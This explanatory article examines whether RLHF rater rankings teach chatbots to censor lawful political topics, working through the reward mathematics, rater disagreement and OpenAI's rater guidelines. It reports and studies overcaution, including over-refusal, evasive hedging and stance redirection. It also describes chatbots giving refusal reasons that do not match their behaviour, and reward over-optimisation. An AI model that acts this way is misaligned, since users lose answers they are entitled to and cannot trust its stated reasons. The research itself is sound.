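# Human ranking of chatbot answers and the charge that it censors topics

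## How a chatbot is trained and where an answer can be held back

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Paid raters read several answers to the same prompt and rank them. A separate model learns to predict those rankings and gives each answer a numerical score, called a reward. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used the method to turn its GPT-3.5 model into ChatGPT, and by the end of 2023 it seemed to be the industry's standard way of steering a model, according to *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023).

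Critics say that this training also teaches chatbots to refuse, dodge or reshape answers on lawful but sensitive subjects without telling the user. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, warned that AI systems with opaque training "risk becoming algorithmic gatekeepers of public discourse". In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission took up the charge, seeking comment on a policy statement about companies that train models to distort factual answers "surreptitiously". In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the premise that companies do this speculative.

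### From predicting text to answering a request

Engineers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing, much of it scraped from the web. They adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of what the text contained but has no settled tendency to do what a person asks. In an example from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), if someone types a question about the capital of France, a base model is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. This is because lists of quiz questions are a common kind of document.

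Suppose someone gives a base model a contested request, such as "Write a short, persuasive case for cutting legal immigration by half." The model may well produce one, since its training text presumably includes many opinion columns like that. It may also produce a list of further essay titles, a quarrel from a forum, or the opposite case. Somebody selected the training text, and the model's output on immigration reflects that mixture, so the base model isn't quite an uncensored original that later training spoils.

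Post-training is all the training done after the base model exists, and its first step is supervised fine-tuning. The company collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to its base model GPT-3, with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. Timoneda cites later work in which about 1,000 prompt-answer pairs were enough. The model generalises from these examples to questions that were not among them, so a small number of answers on sensitive subjects might affect how it answers many other questions. For the immigration request, a rater could write the essay, write it with a closing paragraph for the other side, or write that an assistant does not take positions on politics, and the same technique would train the model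 to imitate any of these answers.

Next, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time on prompts that were mostly ordinary writing tasks, and they probably would not agree more often on prompts about immigration.

Imagine that the model has produced a one-sided essay, an essay with a rebuttal attached, an even-handed overview and a polite refusal. A rater who thinks the user should get what the user asked for puts the one-sided essay on top. Another rater, who has instructions to watch for harm or who simply finds the essay distasteful, puts the overview on top. The comparison data keep the order and lose the reason. (OpenAI's raters did also tick boxes for whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but the reward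 model learned from the rankings.)

That reward model can then score any answer to any prompt. A formula ties the gap between two answers' scores to the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's weights to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used a further 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The raters' preferences therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw. If raters prefer overviews to one-sided essays on a few hundred prompts about abortion and gun control, the chatbot could start writing overviews about immigration too.

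Whether ranking teaches a chatbot to hold back answers depends on what the raters reward, and the early record supports the charge of censorship less than critics tend to assume. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, even for potentially harmful requests, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Timoneda adds that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which would also favour writing what the user asks for. However, OpenAI screened its raters for skill at spotting potentially harmful text, and the finished models still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. The company's researchers also acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the raters and themselves.

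Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and leading companies also have AI models do some of the judging. Human ranking is one part of post-training, so a charge against post-training in general does not necessarily apply to the raters.

### Where the immigration essay can go missing

A company can withhold or alter the essay at six points, four of them before release and two afterwards.

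1. Training text. Developers can leave documents out before the base model exists. Ji and colleagues note that a model is extremely unlikely to write a word that its training text never contained, but also that nobody can easily predict the effect of filtering a collection that often runs to hundreds of terabytes. If restrictionist arguments were scarce in the text, the essay would come out thin and the user would never see a refusal.
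2. Example answers. If the answers for supervised fine-tuning include polite refusals of political requests, the model learns to produce polite refusals of political requests.
3. Rankings. Raters who place cautious answers above direct ones raise the reward for caution. Nobody has to intend a ban on the topic.
4. Written rules. OpenAI publishes a rulebook called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has a "constitution". Raters apply rules of this kind when they judge answers. So can a machine: in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model evaluates and revises answers against a list of principles, with far fewer human labels.
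5. Hidden instructions. The company can place a system prompt, a block of text that the user does not normally see, ahead of the conversation. One added sentence about political topics can change the answer overnight, with no retraining.
6. Filters. A separate program can screen the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or check the answer before it reaches the user. Some systems rewrite the prompt on the way in.

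Users can find it hard to tell where an answer was held back. A message such as "I can't help with that" could come from the model's weights, from the system prompt or from a filter that stopped the request before the model received it. Ji and colleagues also note that the effect of a prompt filter can resemble a refusal by the model itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases an error code showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) were able to test OpenAI's moderation filter separately from its chat models because OpenAI offers the filter to developers as a separate service. Companies mostly disclose only part of the process, however, and Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually cannot say which step produced a given behaviour.

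In March 2026, the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of governments and leaders. It switched off the cloud providers' content filters and supplied its own bland system prompt, which should have removed most of the influence of points five and six. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) still could not determine whether the refusals came from the training data, post-training methods, deliberate restrictions or some combination. This is the central difficulty for the charge against human ranking, because a refusal by a released chatbot shows that something held the answer back, but raters are only one possible cause.

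### The reasons chatbots give

A chatbot's own explanation for a refusal is poor evidence of why it refused. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping. One refusal included the explanation that the model could not create a flyer critiquing Xi "or any other political leader". Yet the same model produced the flyer all five times for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles III. Either the rule did not exist or it was applied very selectively. The Board calls such reasons in general "not a reliable explanation".

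That verdict has a mechanical basis. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model that writes no reasoning before its answer must settle on refusing before it produces its first word. The stated reason comes later, as text that fits a refusal already under way. In an experiment reported in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to try to shift the kind of reason it gave, and in almost every case the model still refused. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by stated reason (none, incapacity, company policy or ethics) and found that most of their models mainly cited ethics. They also had to judge each answer by whether it actually complied, because models sometimes announced a refusal and then complied, or agreed to help and then refused.

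Models that write out their reasoning first are a partial exception. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this reasoning influences the outcome: when they held it fixed, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less. The reasoning is therefore better evidence than the apology at the end, though it still doesn't show which stage of training produced the habit.

### Refusing, evading and changing sides

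A refusal is an answer that declines the request. For example, a user asks for the case for cutting immigration, and the chatbot replies that it does not write persuasive political content.

An evasive answer avoids the substance of a question without openly declining to answer it. The same user gets three paragraphs on how immigration is a complex subject about which people feel strongly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) documents this kind of evasion in models' replies to opinions posted on Reddit. When a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups, models replied with the least contested point in the post, that online discussions can become heated.

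An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless or lawful request that the developer's own rules would allow. For example, a chatbot over-refuses if it will not summarise official border statistics because the prompt contains the word "illegal". A refusal that correctly follows a strict rule is not an over-refusal, even if critics dislike the rule.

In stance redirection, the chatbot argues for a different position from the one the user requested. For example, a user asks for the case for cutting immigration and gets an essay mostly about the benefits of immigration. The Future of Free Speech calls this soft moderation, and found modest evidence of it at a time when outright refusals had become rare.

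Studies differ in what they count as a refusal, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had its human evaluators count any response that seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. The Oversight Board counted satirical poems that contained no criticism, and Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position.

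A changed stance need not reflect anyone's policy, either. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument from an assigned position, then had a second call to the same model read the argument and name the position. Across 112 debate propositions, none of nine models preserved the position more than 70% of the time by default. GPT-5.4 kept "agree strongly" in 99.6% of trials but plain "agree" in only 14.7%. Much of the drift turned a moderate view into a strong one, and it would be odd to call that censorship. Some positions did flip, and arguments that GPT-5.4 wrote in agreement with abandoning the use of AI could be read as disagreement. Part of the error probably comes from the reading step, so the figures overstate how often the writing itself changes the position.

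### Evidence that could support or weaken the charge

A single answer shows very little about whether a chatbot censors a topic. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for criticism of Christianity and got a long condemnation. When they made the matching request about Islam, the model refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered something narrower. Either reply might seem reasonable without the other for comparison. Omissions also have to be identified by comparison. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted a fact about a politician as missing when a model left it out and 80% of the models that described the politician included it.

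Audits, which send a fixed set of prompts to a released model and classify the answers, can establish that a chatbot avoids a subject or treats two sides unequally. If they found equal treatment and few refusals, the charge would be much weaker, whatever the raters had done. Showing that the rankings caused any avoidance requires other evidence. Evidence that companies instructed raters to mark down direct answers to lawful political questions would support the charge, and evidence of the opposite instruction would weaken it. Mathematical analysis of the reward can show whether a mild preference for caution should be expected to grow into a habit of avoidance. Surveys can show whether raters have that preference, and whether users and the wider public share it.

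The most direct test of whether human rankings make a model avoid certain subjects is to train copies of one model that differ only in their comparison data and measure what each copy avoids. Comparing models across countries is a similar test on a larger scale, but the raters' effect is harder to isolate because the training text and the law also vary. If a model avoided a subject just as much before it was trained with a reward model, the cause would have to be the example answers or the text used earlier in training.

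## From rankings to rewards: the mathematics and what it predicts about avoided topics

If a small majority of raters prefers refusals on a topic, the finished chatbot can end up refusing almost every time. Whether it does depends heavily on a single number that the company's engineers choose. The same mathematics predicts that refusals will disappear just as readily when the majority prefers answers.

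The method started with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train software to do things that people can recognise but struggle to specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the contractors' choices, then trained the software until its behaviour scored well on those predictions. Teaching a new behaviour like the backflip took about an hour of human time.

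*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. In 61% of cases, people preferred the summaries from the paper's model with 1.3 billion weights to those Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries from a model about ten times larger, which had only imitated examples, in 43% of cases.

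In 2022 OpenAI extended the method to almost anything its customers typed, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that their roughly 40 contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate.

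### Turning rankings into scores

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so OpenAI's 33,000 rankings yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the engineers dropped ties. Few of these pairs concerned the subjects that critics worry about. Of the prompts they tagged, contractors marked about 7% as sensitive and about 8% as asking for an opinion. The model probably learned much of how it answers political questions from questions about other subjects.

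The step from pairs to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The score of answer A, also called its reward, is r(A), and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.847 gives 70% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds that one beats the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most reward models still use Bradley–Terry. It also warns against treating the comparisons as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable people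 may disagree.

The assumption can also be false. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, which can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tact in the next.

Engineers train the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the raters' choices. For each pair the loss is

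−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

and the engineers average it over all the pairs. Suppose raters compare a refusal with a direct answer many times and choose the refusal in 70% of cases. Equal scores would give an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 0.847 in the refusal's favour gives 0.611, which is the minimum. A gap of 3 gives 0.949, because the scores now badly mispredict the 30% of choices that went the other way. Training therefore pushes the gap towards the one that matches the raters' split.

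In practice, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, to save money. So nobody measured a 70–30 split on any particular question, and the reward model had to learn the split from how different raters judged similar questions.

### The training objective

In the last stage the chatbot writes an answer y to a prompt x, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to increase the average value of

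r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The term π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which has had only supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the chatbot's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement, so a lower β lets the chatbot move further from the starting model to increase its reward.

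Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the output similar to the text on which the reward model was trained, where the scores are more reliable. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range for β at 0.01 to 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because its performance on standard language tests had slipped.

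### A question that raters would rather leave unanswered

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal chatbot π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

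In a simple example, a contested question has only two possible replies, a direct answer and a refusal. The starting model refuses 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. Raters prefer the refusal in 70% of comparisons, so the reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Training multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(0.847/β).

At β = 1, the multiplier is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and refusals rise to about 11%. At β = 0.2, training in effect applies that multiplier five times, for a total of about 69, and the chatbot refuses 78% of the time. At β = 0.1, it applies the multiplier ten times, so the odds of refusal grow almost 4,800-fold and refusals reach 99.6%.

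Now suppose that 70% of comparisons favour the direct answer. The gap changes sign and the multiplier becomes a divisor.

| β | Refusals if raters prefer the refusal in 70% of comparisons | Refusals if raters prefer the answer in 70% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.001% |

InstructGPT, whose raters put helpfulness first, is a rough real-world example of the right-hand column. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they mostly did what the user asked, even when it could cause harm. When the researchers told the model to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

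*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calls InstructGPT's reward model a "censor" model. The label doesn't suit the mechanism very well, because a reward model raises or lowers the number of refusals according to what raters liked. It doesn't block anything, and the released chatbot can answer without it.

The starting model matters too. At β = 1, the chatbot in the example refuses only 11% of the time, although raters favoured refusing in 70% of comparisons, because it began at 5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model never gives a certain answer. No amount of reward will then produce that answer, and the trained model drops a minority opinion altogether. The paper's experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, showed this collapse.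 For refusals, this means that the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning introduce the behaviour, and the rankings determine whether it becomes more common.

At the values of β that engineers use, a small majority can greatly increase refusals. With β = 0.1, a 57% preference for refusing would raise refusals from 5% to 50%. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, a 51.5% preference would be enough. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, a chatbot at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, assuming the starting model favoured neither.

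No real chatbot follows the example this closely. A model can produce an enormous number of texts, but the example treats all refusals as equally good and all answers as equally good. It also describes the result of unlimited training. OpenAI's run used about 256,000 answers to 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt. A refusal that started with a probability of one in ten thousand on some question would probably never have appeared, and the algorithm can't directly reinforce an answer that doesn't appear. The example also treats each question separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights to answer every question. The percentages are best read as showing the direction of the effect and how sharply it depends on β.

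Amplification is sometimes desirable. If a company has decided that a question is out of bounds, a chatbot that refuses it 70% of the time and answers it the other 30% serves nobody. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about facts, arguing that a model that is 90% sure of "yes" should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times and "no" the tenth. Amplification becomes a problem when the split reflects a real difference in values.

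Companies that do without a reward model face the same arithmetic. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts by turning the exact solution around. If the ideal chatbot's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very hard to compute, but Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. The loss for each pair becomes

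−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Engineers minimise this directly. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the chatbot currently has the pair in the wrong order. The example gives the same result. At β = 1, a chatbot that refuses 10.9% of the time instead of 5% has log(0.109/0.05) − log(0.891/0.95) ≈ 0.847, which is the raters' gap. A company that says it no longer uses a reward model will therefore still get the amplification if it trains on people's comparisons.

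### Penalties that spread to harmless questions

The discussion so far covers only questions that raters judged. Raters never saw most of the questions users ask, so the reward model has to generalize to them.

Suppose raters consistently mark down answers that are abusive towards immigrants. The reward model could fit those judgements by giving abusive language a low score. If nearly all the prompts about immigrants invited abuse, it could fit the judgements about as well by giving any substantive answer on the subject a low score. The two rules would agree on almost every pair the raters saw, but a persuasive, civil case for cutting immigration would score well under the first rule and badly under the second.

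Many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, so correct labels don't guarantee a correct reward model. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem. Ouyang and colleagues predicted the consequence when they were considering training models to refuse some instructions. They had not yet trained any refusals, but they warned that the models "could over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions".

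The prediction holds only if the reward model penalizes answering more than declining. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves the ideal chatbot unchanged. A reward model that lowered the score of every response about immigration by the same amount, refusals included, would therefore not affect how the chatbot handles the subject. Low scores for refusals protect against avoidance, and a company gets them if its raters regularly see needless refusals and rank them at the bottom.

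Style has certainly spread in this way. OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. When the researchers later asked the model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging and the reward model learned that preference. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of their advantage over models that had only imitated examples. A general habit of hedging is a mild form of evasion, though neither case involves a refusal.

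Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tested reward models trained on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. On harmless prompts, a model trained only on the harmlessness half picked the answer that raters had found more helpful 49.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A model trained on both halves scored 68.2%, and one trained only on the helpfulness half scored 72.6%.

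Chance-level accuracy means the harmlessness model had learned nothing useful about ordinary questions, not that it had learned to penalize ordinary answers. The modest drop from 72.6% to 68.2% also suggests that harmlessness training does limited damage elsewhere so long as raters also judge plenty of ordinary answers. But the test averages over all harmless prompts, and the charge of censorship concerns the small share that look like harmful ones. The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons for those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for hedging, which was to search for prompts on which the model goes wrong and add them to the data.

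Without such a search, the mistake could last. Casper and colleagues point out that when a reward model undervalues some feature of answers, that feature gradually disappears from the answers raters see. Once a chatbot refuses a question nearly every time, raters comparing its latest outputs will be choosing between refusals, with no direct answer to rank first.

### Raters who disagree

A single reward score has to represent the preferences of everyone who did the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues study the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the judgements but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

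Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to say less about it. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose a great deal. This is probably the best argument that rankings could make a chatbot avoid a topic without anyone wanting to suppress it. If 80% of the feedback went against mentioning the grant, then by Slocum and colleagues' calculation, the chatbot would bring it up about once in a million conversations at β = 0.1.

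The underlying theorem is that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The majority's favourite wins when there are two answers but can lose when there are three or more, so Casper and colleagues' summary of pooling, "the majority wins", is not always right.

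Suppose raters rank three responses to a request for an essay arguing for cuts to immigration: that essay, an even-handed overview, and a refusal. Sixty per cent put the essay first, the overview second and the refusal last. The other forty per cent find the essay objectionable and put the overview first, the refusal second and the essay last. The essay wins 60% of its comparisons. The overview wins 40% against the essay and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 70%. So the overview gets the highest reward, although most raters ranked the essay first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these rankings gives the overview a reward about 0.3 higher than the essay's, and training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the model giving the overview rather than the essay by about 20.

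The refusal comes last in this example, with an average of 20%. If real disagreements resemble it, pooling should produce bland answers more often than refusals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes Borda's rule as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. It lists "minority erasure" and a dissatisfied majority among the rule's expected failures.

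Raters could also change the outcome by ranking dishonestly. If the 60% had put the overview last, below the refusal, the essay would have won. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters have an incentive to do this whenever they know how their rankings will be combined. A politically motivated group could use this tactic in either direction.

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a real reward model is trained on a sparse sample and has to fit one function to all prompts and answers. That can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can put one answer above another even though every rater preferred the second. The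 proof relies on two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount, so it shows that such reversals are possible but gives little indication of how often they happen.

More reassuringly, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling does not harm the ranking if the disagreement is only noise of the same kind for every answer. That assumption is plausible for a request to summarise an email, but much less so for immigration, where an overview mildly satisfies nearly everyone while an essay delights some raters and offends others.

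A further defence is that people who hardly care might choose almost at random, whereas the Pell Grant example assumes that a rater with a faint preference votes as reliably as one with a strong preference. Suppose the 80% who dislike reading about the grant have a gap of only 0.1 between the two answers, and so choose the one without it 52.5% of the time, while the 20% who need it have a gap of 3 and choose the one with it 95% of the time. Pooled, the answer that mentions the grant wins 57% of comparisons, and training would make the chatbot mention it more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) works with raters of this kind. It proves limits on how far the answer that wins the pooled comparisons can fall short of the one with the highest average benefit, even when nobody knows which rater made which choice. Whether raters behave this way on political subjects has to be tested, and a person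 who cares little about a subject may still follow a company's rule about it every time.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer, so a wide range reveals disagreement among raters. Slocum and colleagues attribute the amplification to the KL term, which controls both how closely the chatbot follows the starting model and how varied its answers are. They split the term in two, and with the right setting the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to its support among raters, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give it. They found that quality suffered at that setting and a compromise worked best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims at proportional representation, by a different method.

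Proportionality would not fully resolve the censorship complaint, though, because a chatbot would still refuse a lawful question 30% of the time if 30% of raters preferred refusals.

A more natural solution might be to identify the different kinds of rater and let users choose among them. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, comparisons of two answers can't reveal hidden groups of raters on their own, but rankings of three or more answers might. OpenAI's contractors produced such rankings, but the training loss scored each pair separately, so it didn't use whatever the rankings showed about different types of rater.

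### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

In the worked example, the reward correctly reflected that raters preferred the refusal, but the chatbot exaggerated that preference. The reward can also be wrong. Suppose raters prefer the direct answer in 60% of comparisons on some subject, but the reward model, trained on few examples of it, scores the replies as if raters preferred the refusal in 60%. At β = 0.1, refusals rise from 5% to about 75%, and the raters would be unhappy with the result. InstructGPT's reward model predicted individual choices correctly about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two raters agreed with each other, but that average could easily hide an error on one subject.

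*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher score on the stand-in measure strictly lowers the true score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how it develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train other, smaller reward models. They then trained chatbots against the smaller models and scored the chatbots' answers with the original one.

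The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the true score followed the curve

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which matters for a sensitive subject that makes up a small slice of the data.

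In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. The chatbot moved less far from its starting point, but its true score at any given distance was no better. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, a higher β limits how far a mistaken reward can change the chatbot but doesn't correct the reward.

Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fitted methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A stock phrase of caution is also a simple feature, so models might exploit it too, but neither study looked at refusals or particular topics. Over-optimisation magnifies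 whatever errors the reward model contains, and these could favour flattery or misplaced confidence as easily as hedging.

Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that a chatbot trained for reward would have an incentive to steer people away from challenging topics, where it is likely to score badly. InstructGPT's training gave no such incentive because each episode ended after one prompt and one answer, so influencing the user's next question could not increase the model's reward. A company that rewarded whole conversations would create the incentive, at least in theory.

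## What companies have told their raters to do with sensitive subjects

In its published instructions, OpenAI mostly tells raters to reward answers to political questions, and at least some of the refusals that users complained about violated those instructions. The company first released part of the instructions in February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's launch, alongside the blog post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*

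OpenAI gave its reviewers (its word for raters) guidelines with a few broad categories. Some of the guidance was specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, while some was much looser, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Staff also met the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance, so the written guidelines don't include everything raters were told.

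One section of the released excerpt covers users who raise a "culture war" topic, with examples that include abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights (Kopytoff, 2023, *‘I can’t answer that’*). According to the text reprinted in The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, the chatbot should describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and break loaded questions into simpler factual ones where possible. It should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad.

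If a user asked the chatbot to "write an argument for X", however, it was generally supposed to do so. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the chatbot should provide "without qualifiers". OpenAI made an exception for anything inflammatory or dangerous, which it defined as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery. Even then, the chatbot could describe the arguments historical movements had made.

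A rater who followed this section would rank the one-sided immigration essay above the same essay with a rebuttal attached. But the guidelines also list "inappropriate content" that the chatbot should decline to write. The list includes hate speech, harassment, glorification of violence and sexual material, but also "content attempting to influence the political process". OpenAI presumably had campaign material in mind, but a persuasive essay on immigration fits the description well enough that one conscientious rater could mark it down while another, relying on the culture-war section, ranked it first. With the low β that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, even a slight tilt among the raters could in theory determine whether the chatbot learns to write such essays.

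The advice against taking positions has a similar weakness. OpenAI wanted the chatbot to keep its own views out of its answers, and a chatbot that refuses to answer fully meets that goal.

### The poem about Donald Trump

OpenAI published the post after weeks of complaints, mostly from American conservatives. The best-known complaint came after ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" but wrote one calling Joe Biden "a leader with a heart so true", as USA Today reported in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023).

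The refusal did happen. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that an editor at a media-bias website opened a new account on 31 January 2023, asked for both poems and got only the one about Biden. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact checks, records that the fact-checking site Snopes reached the same conclusion that day. Fox News Digital also confirmed the refusal, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*.

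The reasons ChatGPT gave varied from one test to the next. USA Today reported its reason as not being programmed to write anything "partisan, biased or political in nature", and Fox reported it as having no personal opinions. Either reason would also have ruled out the Biden poem. AllSides was told that it was inappropriate to admire people associated with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". That is a judgement on Trump, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule against favouring any political group.

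Thapa (2023) reports in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* that the problem had been fixed by 3 February. OpenAI might have retrained the model in those few days, added a hidden instruction, or done nothing while users happened to get different answers. Although the poem is good evidence that ChatGPT treated two politicians unequally, it does little to show that raters had taught it to.

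Users also complained that the chatbot refused to argue for fossil fuels and would not use a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear explosion. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that no AI can be politically neutral but told USA Today that OpenAI had "overcorrected". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said that ChatGPT's training taught it to avoid politically charged topics.

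OpenAI called many of the concerns valid and acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't. It had told reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, so it described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features".

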